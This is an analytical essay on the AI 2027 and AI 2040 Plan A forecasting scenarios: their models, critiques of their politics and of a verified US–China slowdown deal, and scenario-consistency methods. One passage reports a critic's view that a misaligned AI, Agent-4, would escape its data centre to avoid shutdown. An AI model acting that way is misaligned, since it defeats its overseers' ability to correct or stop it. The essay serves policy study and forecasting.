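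| Timelines | The date came from Kokotajlo's own median, which drew partly on a crude early version of one model, and later versions served mostly as a check |
| Takeoff | It informed the choice of milestones and their multipliers, but the authors don't remember clearly whether it changed the pace |
| AI goals | Early versions largely decided what the AI systems ultimately want |
| Security | It confirmed that a theft was likely and informed decisions about cyberattacks, without causing large changes |

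By this account, the team used the timelines model to check the story rather than to generate it. Kokotajlo said that they would have rewritten the scenario if the model had led them to think 2027 was implausible. This was a weak test, because Lifland's 80% interval for a superhuman coder ran from 2025 to 2039, and a story set in 2032 would also have passed.

The website also made the connection look closer than it was, because its graph of rising time horizons appeared to come from the timelines model. In December 2025, AI 2027 announced a mistake in how the original curve had been generated and added an actual trajectory from the model.

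The takeoff supplement did more to shape the story. For each step between milestones, it estimates how long human researchers would take, then shortens that time by a multiplier to allow for help from AI. These multipliers are in dispute. According to the supplement, the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slow end, they would take five years, with a presidential election during that time.

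A review of AI 2027 in *Inference Magazine* argues that the scenario's multipliers for research speed are too high from the start. In the story, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder in March 2027 and makes algorithmic progress four times as fast. Each copy would have only about 25 H100s for experiments, by the review's calculation. Researchers already have more ideas than chips to test them on, so extra coders would mostly be waiting for chips too. The reviewer expects superhuman coders to make research between 20% and three times faster.

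Alexander answers that cleverer researchers get more out of the same chips. The team asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go if they had many AI assistants but no more computing power, and according to Astral Codex Ten, most said somewhat faster. That is compatible with both the review's range and the story's factor of four. The difference matters for the political half because, at a multiplier of 3, a two-month lead equals six months of ordinary algorithmic progress instead of almost three years, and officials would have much less reason to treat it as decisive.

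### Why the story is set in 2027

When the authors published the scenario, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. A median can be later than the most likely year because AGI could arrive decades after that year but can't arrive in the past. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

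The writing method also favours an early date, as Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. Authors who always choose the most plausible next step leave out wars, tariffs, terrorist attacks and scandals, because each is unlikely at any given moment. Most such surprises would slow AI down. If a long delay has a 3% chance of starting each month, no delay is always the most plausible next step, but the chance of avoiding one for 30 months is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. Harms calls the *AI 2027* scenario unrealistically smooth, though he adds that including any particular surprise would have made it less likely.

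The year 2027 was also Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Later modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028, and the team considered shifting the story by a year. They decided against it because it would have taken a lot of time and, in Kokotajlo's view, would not have changed the implications much.

This is reasonable for the technical half, since AI could get out of control in much the same way a year later. It is less convincing for the political half, because the committee would then vote in October 2028, only weeks before a presidential election. In the story, 60% of Americans already disapprove of OpenBrain in July 2027. A President whose party was about to face those voters might well push for a slowdown, and the challenger might promise one.

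### Objections to its governments and companies

Harms agrees with the main warning of AI 2027, and his best guess is that humans lose control in 2028, but he disagrees with much of the scenario's politics. In his MIRI commentary, he objects to giving OpenBrain a lead of at least three months over its American competitors. He thinks the top companies are nearly level and will stay close because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results. AI 2027 predicts that the gaps will widen as the leader uses its better models to build the next ones.

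AI Futures Project has since partly conceded the point. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and explores a world in which two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain. There, one committee can't do much by itself. If OpenBrain paused for two months, it would lose its lead to another American company whatever China did, so the government would have to slow all three companies at once.

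Harms also doubts that China would "wake up" in mid-2026. He thinks leaders usually change their minds gradually unless there is a shock on the scale of ChatGPT's release, and that China is comfortable following closely behind. He expects Chinese spies to take algorithmic secrets, but doubts that Beijing would sacrifice agents to steal a model. He doesn't think this affects the overall story much, because nationalising Chinese AI companies could alarm Washington just as a theft would.

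That depends on how strong China is. Harms would not be surprised if China were level with America or even ahead by August 2027, with better algorithms making up for fewer chips. In that case, Washington would be afraid with or without a theft. In AI 2027, China has half of OpenBrain's computing power, and its chips are worse on average and harder to connect. If China is that weak and doesn't steal Agent-2, OpenBrain may keep a lead of six months or more, and the pressure to race is much lower, which is why the plot depends on the theft.

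Harms sees a blockade of Taiwan by August 2027 as fairly likely, and he expects the resulting shortages to delay Agent-4. In AI 2027, Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan in the same month, but chips keep reaching America. Here Harms's version has the stronger feedback between politics and technology, because a political decision directly slows AI development.

The *Inference Magazine* review of AI 2027 finds the leaders too reckless. In the race ending, the oversight committee is "jubilant" at the prospect of beating China. The reviewer argues that great powers fear anything that undermines nuclear deterrence, even when it favours them, because a frightened rival is dangerous. On this view, both sides would want to check each other's capabilities and keep the competition economic. Harms, by contrast, thinks the President is too sensible. He finds Trump wildly unpredictable and doubts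 that Trump would reliably defer to advisers or make AI his second priority.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defends the scenario's picture of instability. He argues that if superintelligence gives whoever has it a decisive advantage, the first country to get it has a strong incentive to use it immediately, and the country in second place has an incentive to do something drastic first, such as bombing data centres. At best, this danger leads both sides to negotiate. He compares the situation to the late 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann wanted America to attack the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons. The review also cites Bertrand Russell, who argued that America should threaten the Soviet Union with war, or start one, before it got the bomb.

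America took neither man's advice, which supports the reviewer's view that leaders are more cautious than strategists. The example is weaker evidence against the scene in AI 2027 where the President refuses a treaty that would end his lead. Refusing a treaty is a much smaller step than starting a war, and the President refuses because he believes he is winning.

The review also complains that every country except America and China has only a minor role. Britain has an agreement to test OpenBrain's models before deployment, but the company defines deployment as release outside the company, so the British government learns nothing. In October 2027, European leaders, India, Israel and Russia join China in demanding a pause, but they have no effect. Both the reviewer and Harms expect companies to keep releasing strong models to attract customers and investors, which would keep other governments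 better informed. Alexander thinks that once research accelerates sharply, companies will instead prefer to spend their computing power on more research. Whether allies find out in time to act therefore depends partly on how companies choose to use their chips.

Harms criticises the slowdown ending most harshly, saying it contains "wildly optimistic miracles". He expects political leaders to treat a misaligned AI like a difficult employee and ask for better oversight, when they need a different kind of AI. He thinks a country that went back to an older model would fall behind its rival. If both countries agreed to pause, he expects both would cheat, and people who wanted to go faster would take their models to other countries. He also thinks Agent-4 would have read AI 2027, realised that the committee might shut it down, and escaped from its data centre as a precaution.

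Harms acknowledges in his MIRI commentary that the slowdown ending of AI 2027 was not meant to be realistic. That answers the objection that it is too optimistic, but AI 2027 still has no forecast of what would probably happen after a vote to slow down. Harms's objections amount to a rough forecast, in which the vote usually fails to save anyone.

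## Fixing what states do and predicting the consequences

In AI 2040: Plan A, the AI Futures Project takes the main governments' actions as given and predicts what would follow. In the scenario, an American President proposes a deal in 2029 to slow AI development, China accepts, and the deal delays superintelligence until 2040.

The scenario's website keeps changing, so published figures for the same quantity often differ. In *What Is AI 2040?*, Hamamoto (2026) reread the scenario and its supplements on 4 October and had to correct several numbers in his own July summary.

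### Assumptions and predictions

The line between the recommended deal and its predicted effects leaves the status of some events unclear:

| Part of the scenario | Status |
|---|---|
| Without a deal, AI would take over all AI research in 2030 | Default date, to which lead author Thomas Larsen gave even odds when the project began |
| America proposes a deal in 2029 | Stipulated |
| China accepts | The plot needs it, but the authors also argue that it is in China's interest |
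| Economic growth, employment and computing power under the deal | Predicted |
| Governments ban a risky training method in 2031 and pause AI progress in 2035 | Unclear, because these are effects of the deal but also recommended choices |

In the scenario, China accepts America's offer because America has a large lead in AI by 2029 and Beijing fears what America might do if it reached superintelligence first. China's acceptance is therefore a conditional forecast, P(acceptance given an American offer), which readers can dispute on its own. Scott Alexander, who rewrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good choices in it, while other countries behave naturally and may try to thwart the plan.

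The last row of the table matters for the authors' claim that Plan A would make catastrophe less likely. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether they expect governments to keep deciding wisely or only hope so. If the scenario assumes wise decisions, it shows what wise governments could do with the deal, which is a much weaker claim than that the deal would lead governments to decide wisely.

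### How the deal works

Neither government has to trust the other. In the first year, owners of large data centres and their suppliers publicly declare their main purchases and sales of chips, and each side inspects the other's sites. All new training stops, although companies can still run existing models. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. Most other countries then join.

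Hamamoto describes four principles under which research restarts in 2030. Governments slow progress whenever they need time to make it safe. Companies publish almost all their AI research, while people's use of the models stays private. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Governments steer progress towards larger computers instead of better algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, each country would regulate its own companies and check what other countries were doing, with no single global regulator.

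To discourage either side from leaving the deal, China builds new data centres in Canada and America builds them in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, America and Canada would try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy them first. America would do the same to its own data centres in Mongolia. The scenario calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive.

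### Turning cheating into a number of chips

The authors partly replace the political question of whether China would cheat with the technical question of how many chips it could hide and what it could do with them. They count chips in H100-equivalents, as AI 2027 did. In one online exchange about the plan, the covert project had about 500,000 of these, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. That is 0.25% of the total, so a calculation that would occupy all the world's chips for a day would take the covert project 400 days.

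The supplement on covert projects gives a higher estimate. As quoted in *Additional research for Plan A*, its 80% interval for the share China could divert is 0.1% to 1.4%, and the median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for detection. The same calculation would take 1,000 days at 0.1% and 71 days at 1.4%.

Better algorithms could erase much of this disadvantage. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the rate CFG estimated, each chip would do 243 times as much after five years. 500,000 hidden chips would then match about 120 million chips running 2029 algorithms, more than half of the world's total in 2029. A covert project would get these improvements too, because the deal makes research public. The proposal is therefore to limit algorithmic progress and add chips instead. By 2034 in the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents, and 500,000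 is less than a thousandth of one percent of that.

This makes part of the problem much easier to check, but the estimate still depends on political assumptions. The supplement assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal, that America carries out its side competently, and that China avoids leaving "unambiguous evidence of violation". If China started earlier, or if America ignored good but ambiguous evidence for fear of losing the deal, China could probably hide more. The estimate also gives no probability that China would try to divert chips at all.

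In the LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a reader asked what would happen if a covert project found a brain-like design that needed far less computing power. The reply was that such leaps have been rare, and that a critic should explain why anyone would try harder to find one under Plan A. One possible reason is that a government that had few chips and was barred from using the usual methods would have a strong motive to look.

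### Growth and jobs under the deal

Even with the slowdown, the authors predict an economy that grows faster than any in history. Hamamoto gives these figures from the October version:

| Year | Projection |
|---|---|
| 2032 | Real GDP grows by about 50%, and AI and robots do about 20% of all work by economic value |
| 2033 | The employment rate is 52% |
| 2035 | AI and robots do about 85% of all work by economic value |
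| 2038 | The employment rate is 17% |

A footnote quoted under the AI Futures Project's announcement has world GDP growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year, compared with 15% a year in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. The summary of Kokotajlo's interview in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* has even faster growth, about 85% by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans in jobs by 2036–37.

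These predictions assume negotiated limits on AI progress and robot production, and the authors expect that growth would be faster without them. The limits also raise money, because companies pay for permits to use computing power and robots. The American government distributes most of the revenue to its adult citizens, who each get $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars. People elsewhere get an average of $1,200 and $9,000 in those years. The authors don't consider this fair but describe it as "a concession to political reality", so a political forecast has shaped their recommendation.

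According to Hamamoto, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts that 50% growth in a single year is realistic and considers even 50% over five years extraordinary for a rich country. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls *Plan A* too optimistic but thinks the plan would survive much smaller economic effects. He is right about verification, because inspectors can count chips whether GDP grows by 5% or 50%. But if jobs disappeared as quickly as *Plan A* predicts and growth was much slower, the payments would be far smaller, and American voters might turn against the deal that limits growth.

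### The authors' odds

Fixing what governments do makes it possible to compare several policies. Lifland estimated what would happen if America attempted each plan from early 2029. The table gives his median estimates, followed by the range of probabilities that five authors gave for the plan happening. All the figures come from Hamamoto's article. "Takeover" here means takeover by *misaligned* AI, whose goals differ from those its developers intended.

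| Plan | Avoids takeover by misaligned AI | Leads to a great future | Plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Slow down through a verified international deal | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: Sabotage Chinese AI and spend the longer lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: Slow down through American regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
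| D: Race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The authors most want Plan A, but all five think Plan D is the most likely. In an interview, Kokotajlo gave a 5–20% chance to Plan A "or something like it", a broader category that should be more likely than Plan A alone.

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. But a government that attempts Plan A has probably seen different evidence about AI than one that keeps racing, and clear evidence of danger might also make companies more careful. Some of the gap between 72% and 25% could therefore come from the circumstances in which governments choose each plan.

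Multiplying the two columns gives the chance that Plan A happens and humanity avoids a takeover, which ranges from about 2% (0.03 × 0.72) to about 11% (0.15 × 0.72).

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports another estimate by the authors, a chance of roughly 48% that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the yearly risk *h* is constant, then

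1 − (1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.48

which gives *h* = 1 − 0.52^(1/10), or about 6.3%. At that rate, a deal made in 2029 has a 68% chance of remaining intact until the pause in 2035 and a 49% chance of remaining intact until 2040. The actual risk would probably rise and fall with elections and changes in the balance of power.

Friedman's wording suggests that the 48% chance of failure is conditional on governments adopting Plan A. The five authors put the chance of adoption between 3% and 15%, so the chance that Plan A is adopted and then fails can't be as high as 48%. If the 48% is conditional on adoption, the chance that Plan A is adopted and stays intact for ten years is between 0.03 × 0.52 and 0.15 × 0.52, or about 1.6% to 7.8%.

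If the 48% and the 72% refer to the same deal, then even if humanity avoided a takeover in every case where the deal stayed intact, those cases would account for only 52 of the 72 percentage points. The other 20 would have to come from the 48 points in which the deal fails or suffers serious damage. The forecast would then be that humanity avoids a takeover in at least two-fifths of those cases, perhaps because the deal had already allowed several years of safety research.

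Which plan to recommend also depends on how long the deal would last. *AI 2040 Plan A* is partly sympathetic to Plan S, an indefinite halt to the development of more capable AI. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes its advice to prefer Plan S if the deal is stable and more capable AI would either do little for safety research or be too dangerous. *AI 2040 Plan A* favours Plan A on the grounds that a halt could collapse within about a decade, and a new race would then start with less safety research done. Two people who agree about the technology could therefore recommend different plans because they disagree about what the US and Chinese governments will do.

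### Scenario scrutiny

The plan is presented as a story instead of an ordinary policy paper in order to subject it to *scenario scrutiny*. In this method, someone with a policy proposal writes a detailed, plausible future in which it works, and looks for places where the story becomes hard to write. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing.

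AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* applies the test to several proposals, including making AI developers legally liable for harm. In the AI 2027 scenario, liability would not help OpenBrain decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Liability might still be useful against other dangers, according to the paper, but its supporters should describe a future in which it makes a difference and ask how likely that future is. Similarly, someone who wants America to "win the race" to AGI should explain what America would do with a one-year lead once China began racing to catch up.

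The test also changed Plan A, which originally had America and China pause before either had a superhuman coder. Much of the technology for verifying a pause turned out not to exist, so the revised scenario adds a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story. This also changed the plan's recommendations for what governments should do now. Someone who only argued for a treaty in general terms could easily have missed the problem.

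The paper doesn't claim that a plausible success story proves a policy is good. It compares the story to the blueprint in a builder's bid, which a client should demand but which isn't enough to win the contract. One reader objected to the equilibrium question because leaders such as Trump often act on ego or whim. The paper had already noted that actors don't always pursue their interests well, but it asks writers to give an explicit reason when this happens.

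### Objections to assuming cooperation

Friedman argues that a stress test can't assume the political change a policy depends on. In Plan A, an alarmed President quickly reorganises private companies and commits the United States to a decade of inspections, although Congress controls spending, courts protect property and a formal treaty needs the Senate. China opens up to independent auditors. Friedman thinks the plan gives each country the other's strengths. He adds that it aims to account for about 99% of the world's AI computing power, but its authors' assessment lists core verification work as not started or behind schedule.

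A reader also commented under the AI Futures Project's announcement that the scenario's politicians leave AI companies in private hands, even though many voters dislike those companies and the politicians have accepted by 2028 that superintelligence is coming and that the race with China should determine how they deal with it. Plan B does consider a project under the President's control. Participants in the workshop on government-led AI development gave such a project an average probability of 34%, so Plan A excludes a fairly likely development.

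The authors reply that critics should compare Plan A with other plans for superintelligence, not with a fantasy in which nobody makes hard choices. That is a fair standard for choosing between plans that a government is willing to try, but it doesn't answer Friedman, because the story tests the deal only once America has offered it. An adviser with one year to influence a President also needs to know whether the deal is achievable, and the authors offer little more on that than their estimate of 3–15%.

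Friedman also doubts that any version of the bargain would suit both sides. Washington would probably refuse Plan A, which offers China American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China would see any need for a deal, since China is only about eight months behind in AI and leads in batteries, drones, industrial robots and much else.

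A toy model shows what the disagreement turns on. Let *V* be the value of winning the race, *p* the chance of winning that America's leaders give themselves, *q* the chance that China's leaders give themselves, and *c* the cost each side expects from racing, including the risk of losing control of AI. America will accept a deal worth at least pV − c, and China one worth at least qV − c. A deal that divides V between them can satisfy both only if

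(p + q − 1) × V ≤ 2c

Suppose V is 100 and America's leaders put their chance of winning at 0.8. If China's leaders put theirs at 0.2, even a tiny shared danger is enough for a deal. If they put it at 0.5, a deal requires each side to expect a loss of at least 15 from that danger.

An AI Futures Project author answered the critique by arguing that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal but America would have more, because the side that is falling behind usually wants one. In the model, this holds if both sides agree about who is falling behind, so that *p* falls when *q* rises, but not if both expect to win. The deal's inspections would help correct that optimism, but they begin only after both sides have signed.

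Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, considers enforceable AI agreements politically untenable for both countries at present, but this does not rule out one in 2029. *Plan A by AI 2040* compares such an agreement with the Baruch Plan, America's failed 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy. It judges that the Baruch Plan was not hopelessly far from working, and that the case against an AI deal is not obviously stronger than the case against that plan. But the nuclear powers took many years to reach an agreement, and Plan A needs one by 2029.

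The third objection concerns disputes that arise after both sides sign. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't. The President calls Xi Jinping, they shout and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A has detailed rules for detecting a dangerous project and destroying computers, but none for settling a dispute like this one. It contrasts the plan with the World Trade Organization, whose procedures are supposed to prevent disputes from being settled by raw power.

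The missing rules also make the threat of destruction less stable. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but experts would have to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous, and they often disagree. China might also trigger the destruction to gain an advantage if it depended less on AI chips than America does.

The author who replied said that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He argued that public research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments handled each dispute as it arose. The critic answered that leaders would hesitate to place their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing the rules. The critic's argument is the stronger one about whether states would adopt the deal, because a deal can leave the world better off and still look too risky for leaders to sign.

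The critic also worried that giving inspectors access to AI systems would let governments spy on everyone who used those systems. The author replied that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, and that Plan A would still work with much more private use. Another participant asked why China would choose Plan A over the same deal without the privacy protections. The authors stipulate one version of the deal, and so avoid asking whether both governments would prefer a similar version that is worse for the public.

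The authors have since become more flexible about the first step. Hamamoto reports that in August they suggested starting with American regulation and then trying to extend it into an international agreement. They argued that slower American progress would also slow China, which would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer advanced algorithms to steal. Friedman similarly recommends beginning with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. If America regulated first, forecasters could see whether Congress passed a law and how Beijing reacted before estimating the chance of a full deal.

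## Testing whether the assumptions fit together

However a writer combines forecasts of AI capability and state behaviour, the scenario can contain assumptions that are reasonable separately but make no sense together. For example, AI progress might stall in 2027, yet frightened governments sign an emergency treaty in 2029. A scenario is internally consistent if its assumptions can all be true at once and its actors respond to what happens in it. Many writers check this by rereading their drafts and asking colleagues for objections. Planners in defence, energy and climate research have developed more systematic tests, which writers of AI scenarios can also use.

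### Striking out pairs that cannot coexist

The simplest test is to judge every pair of values and strike out the pairs that cannot coexist, as in CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. This test is called cross-consistency assessment and comes from morphological analysis, a method that the astronomer Fritz Zwicky founded. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) explains how to do it with a group of experts.

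Zwicky worked by hand and allowed only two answers, possible or impossible. Ritchey adds a middle answer for pairs that are possible but unlikely or problematic. He also wants the group to record why it rejected a pair, and distinguishes three kinds of reason. The AI examples in this table are invented:

| Reason for rejecting a pair | Ritchey's example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| The values contradict each other | Sweden builds bomb shelters only in its largest cities, and everyone gets shelter of the same quality | One developer is a year ahead of all others, and two developers share the lead |
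| The pair conflicts with what we know about the world | A disaster plan relies on preventing earthquakes | A blockade cuts off Taiwan's chips, and the supply of advanced AI chips doubles that year |
| The group thinks the pair should not happen | A fire service gets specialised equipment without training for it | A government takes over an AI company and stops all safety testing |

The last reason can easily distort a political forecast. Ritchey warns groups not to let ideological arguments pass as evidence. Someone who thinks an arms race would be disastrous might mark "both governments understand the danger" and "both governments race" as incompatible. But governments have knowingly done dangerous things before, so the pair is possible and a planner needs to see it.

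Before judging the values, Ritchey asks whether the two factors affect each other directly. Suppose a group has decided that a blockade of Taiwan rules out fast progress, and that slow progress rules out an arms race. Together, these judgements already exclude a blockade with an arms race. If the group also strikes out that pair directly, it counts the same reason twice. If it later decides that states might race even when progress is slow, the direct ban would still exclude the future in which a blockade starts an arms race.

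The test usually removes most combinations. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) gives a typical reduction of 90% or even 99%, whereas CFG's rules removed 59%. The smaller reduction doesn't necessarily mean CFG's analysis was weak. Ritchey notes that models of the distant future often exclude little, because few people can confidently say what won't happen. A team that claimed to have ruled out 99% of the possible political responses to AI would need to justify that claim.

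Kilian and colleagues made a larger attempt on AI, using experts' judgements. According to Convergence Analysis, they listed 14 factors, including the technical approach behind advanced AI, race dynamics and international governance. The factors have 47 possible values in total, which make 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts about each factor and used morphological analysis to find four scenarios that best represented clusters of the answers. Convergence Analysis points out that these scenarios can predict the future only as well as the experts can. The method identifies which assumptions experts think belong together, so if most of them misunderstand how governments work, the scenarios will contain the same mistake.

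Going through the pairs is also a good way to find badly defined factors. Ritchey calls the process a "garbage detector". CFG's list of factors defines a narrow American lead over China as less than a year, but the explanation of the rule that uses this factor defines it as at least a year. Readers need to know which definition applies before they can judge whether a narrow lead is compatible with a clear front-runner.

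The biggest limitation is that three values can be compatible in pairs but incompatible as a group. Fast progress can coexist with American restraint if China is advancing the technology, and with Chinese restraint if America is. America and China can also both restrain themselves. But if a scenario combines all three values, it is unclear who is producing the fast progress. CFG also judged some triplets, which helps, but the number of judgements grows quickly.

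Cross-consistency assessment also ignores cause and effect. Ritchey asks only whether two values can coexist. The United States can show restraint while China races, at least for a while, so the assessment keeps that pair, even though the United States might abandon its restraint as soon as it noticed China racing.

### Adding up the pushes

*Cross-impact balance*, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed in 2001, takes account of who influences whom. Experts score how strongly each value of a factor promotes or hinders each value of every other factor, usually from −3 to +3. For example, they score America's influence on China separately from China's influence on America. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) sets out the method and proves many of its mathematical properties.

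To test a scenario, the analyst adds up the pushes on every possible value of each factor. The scenario is consistent if each value it contains has the highest total for its factor, with ties allowed. In symbols, a scenario z is consistent if

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

for every factor j and every value l that factor could have. Here zᵢ is the scenario's value for factor i, and Cᵢⱼ(k, l) is the push that value k of factor i exerts on value l of factor j.

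Weimer-Jehle illustrates this with five people who can each approve of a statement, reject it or be indifferent. Of the 243 (3⁵) possible combinations of opinions, only two are consistent with how the people influence each other. Either all five are indifferent, or Nancy and Max approve and the other three reject the statement. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both cases although neither influences the other directly, so someone comparing only those two would have no reason to expect them to agree.

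An invented example applies the method to AI. It has three factors: the pace of AI progress (fast or slow), American policy (race or restrain) and Chinese policy (race or restrain). This table gives the pushes towards fast progress and towards racing:

| Source of the push | On pace | On America | On China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | | +1 | +1 |
| America races | +2 | | +2 |
| China races | +1 | +2 | |

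A push of +2 towards racing is also a push of −2 towards restraint. A push changes sign when the factor causing it takes its opposite value, so American restraint pushes China −2 towards racing, and slow progress pushes each state −1 towards racing. A positive total therefore favours fast progress or racing, and a negative total favours slow progress or restraint.

| Pace | America | China | Total for fast | Total for America racing | Total for China racing | Consistent? |
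|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Race | Race | +3 | +3 | +3 | Yes |
| Fast | Race | Restrain | +1 | −1 | +3 | No |
| Fast | Restrain | Race | −1 | +3 | −1 | No |
| Fast | Restrain | Restrain | −3 | −1 | −1 | No |
| Slow | Race | Race | +3 | +1 | +1 | No |
| Slow | Race | Restrain | +1 | −3 | +1 | No |
| Slow | Restrain | Race | −1 | +1 | −3 | No |
| Slow | Restrain | Restrain | −3 | −3 | −3 | Yes |

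Only two of the eight scenarios pass this test. Fast progress with restraint on both sides passed every pairwise check, but it fails here because neither state is pushing progress forward.

The survival of restraint is less encouraging than it looks, because it follows from assuming that slow progress discourages racing exactly as much as fast progress encourages it. The example includes no evidence for that assumption. Weimer-Jehle proves that if switching every value to its opposite leaves the pushes the same, the mirror image of any consistent scenario is also consistent. The assumption gives the example this symmetry, so once the race survived, mutual restraint had to survive too.

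Suppose an expert on government argues that fast progress would frighten both states into restraint. The analyst changes the push from fast progress on each state from +1 to −3 and leaves the push from slow progress at −1. In the scenario with fast progress and two racing states, each state's total for racing is now 2 − 3 = −1, so both would prefer restraint. That scenario is now inconsistent, as the other six already were, and only slow progress with mutual restraint remains consistent. Changing one judgement about how governments react has ruled out a scenario without any change to the technical assumptions.

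If the expert had chosen −2 instead of −3, each state's total for racing would have been zero. Ties are allowed, so the race would still have counted as consistent. Few people could explain why they chose −3 over −2, so an analyst should publish the result for both.

The choice of scale matters little. Weimer-Jehle shows that multiplying all the pushes on one factor by the same positive number changes nothing, so the outcome depends on their relative size. In this example, the analyst has to compare how much Washington fears fast AI progress with how much it fears a racing China. The first fear is a reaction to the technical half of the scenario and the second is a reaction to another government, so they have no common unit. With this method, the analyst at least has to make the comparison openly, whereas a storyline can leave it implicit in a scene where a President makes a decision.

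Adding up separate pushes can also misrepresent a decision that depends on a combination of circumstances. Suppose America would race if progress were fast and China restrained itself, because America could win outright. It would also race if progress were slow and China raced, because keeping up would be fairly safe. In the other two situations, it would restrain itself. Separate pushes from pace and from China can't produce this pattern. Taken together, the two situations in which America races contain the same four pushes as the two in which it doesn't, so the totals for each pair must be equal. Weimer-Jehle proves that analysts can represent such cases by adding factors, but they first have to notice that the factors are needed.

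Despite these limitations, the method can catch omissions by experienced teams. When climate researchers applied it to a set of global emissions scenarios published in 2000, they found that the four main storylines varied widely in internal consistency. The set also had too few examples of one type of carbon-intensive future.

### Stable futures and the routes to them

The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes CIB as a way to identify possible stable futures. A consistent scenario is one that would tend to last once the world was in it. The basic method gives no dates and doesn't show how the world would get there.

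An inconsistent scenario can still happen, and it can matter a great deal while it lasts. Early in AI 2027, American companies are racing and China has not yet committed to doing so. In the original example, this is the combination of fast progress, an American race and Chinese restraint, which fails the consistency test because China has a total of +3 for racing. The failure correctly predicts that the General Secretary will join the race next. But a planner who kept only the consistent scenarios would have discarded the one describing the months before that decision, when diplomacy might have been easiest.

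A consistent scenario can also be very hard to reach. Suppose the world starts with fast progress and two racing states, and the original pushes apply. If America alone restrains itself, its total for racing is still +3, so it will probably soon start racing again. If both states restrain themselves at the same time, each has a total of −1 for racing, so both stick to restraint and progress slows. In this example, restraint lasts only if it is mutual, which is the basic hope behind *AI 2040: Plan A*. But the calculation doesn't include the chance that both governments would act together. Slow progress with mutual restraint would pass the test equally well whether that chance were 50% or 1%, so passing is a reason to take a scenario seriously but not an estimate of its probability.

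Analysts can look for routes to consistent scenarios with a procedure called succession. They start with an inconsistent scenario, change its values to those with the highest totals, and recalculate. They repeat this until they reach a consistent scenario or a repeating cycle. Weimer-Jehle describes four rules for choosing which values to change at each step. All four find the same consistent scenarios, but the routes can differ.

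In the original example, if the analyst changes every inconsistent value at once, two of the eight starting points lead to the race and two lead to mutual restraint. The other four lead to a cycle in which America and China keep swapping policies, each reacting to what the other has just stopped doing. If the analyst changes only the value with the largest inconsistency, the cycle disappears and four starting points lead to each of the two consistent scenarios. Real governments don't all change policy at the same moment, so the cycle may be an artefact of changing every value at once.

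Some cycles make more political sense. Suppose fast progress pushes each state away from racing (−3), as the expert on government argued, but slow progress reassures the states and pushes each towards racing (+3). Then none of the eight scenarios is consistent. If every inconsistent value changes at once, fast progress frightens both states into restraint, restraint slows progress, and slow progress reassures the states, so they start racing again. Someone who looked only for consistent scenarios would find none, even though this pattern of alarm and complacency is plausible.

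Several researchers have tried to add time to the method. One version, dynamic cross-impact balance, divides the future into periods. If a factor reaches a set threshold in one period, experts write a new set of pushes for the next. This resembles how AI 2027 was written, one period at a time. Experts using dynamic cross-impact balance may have to return repeatedly as the possible futures branch.

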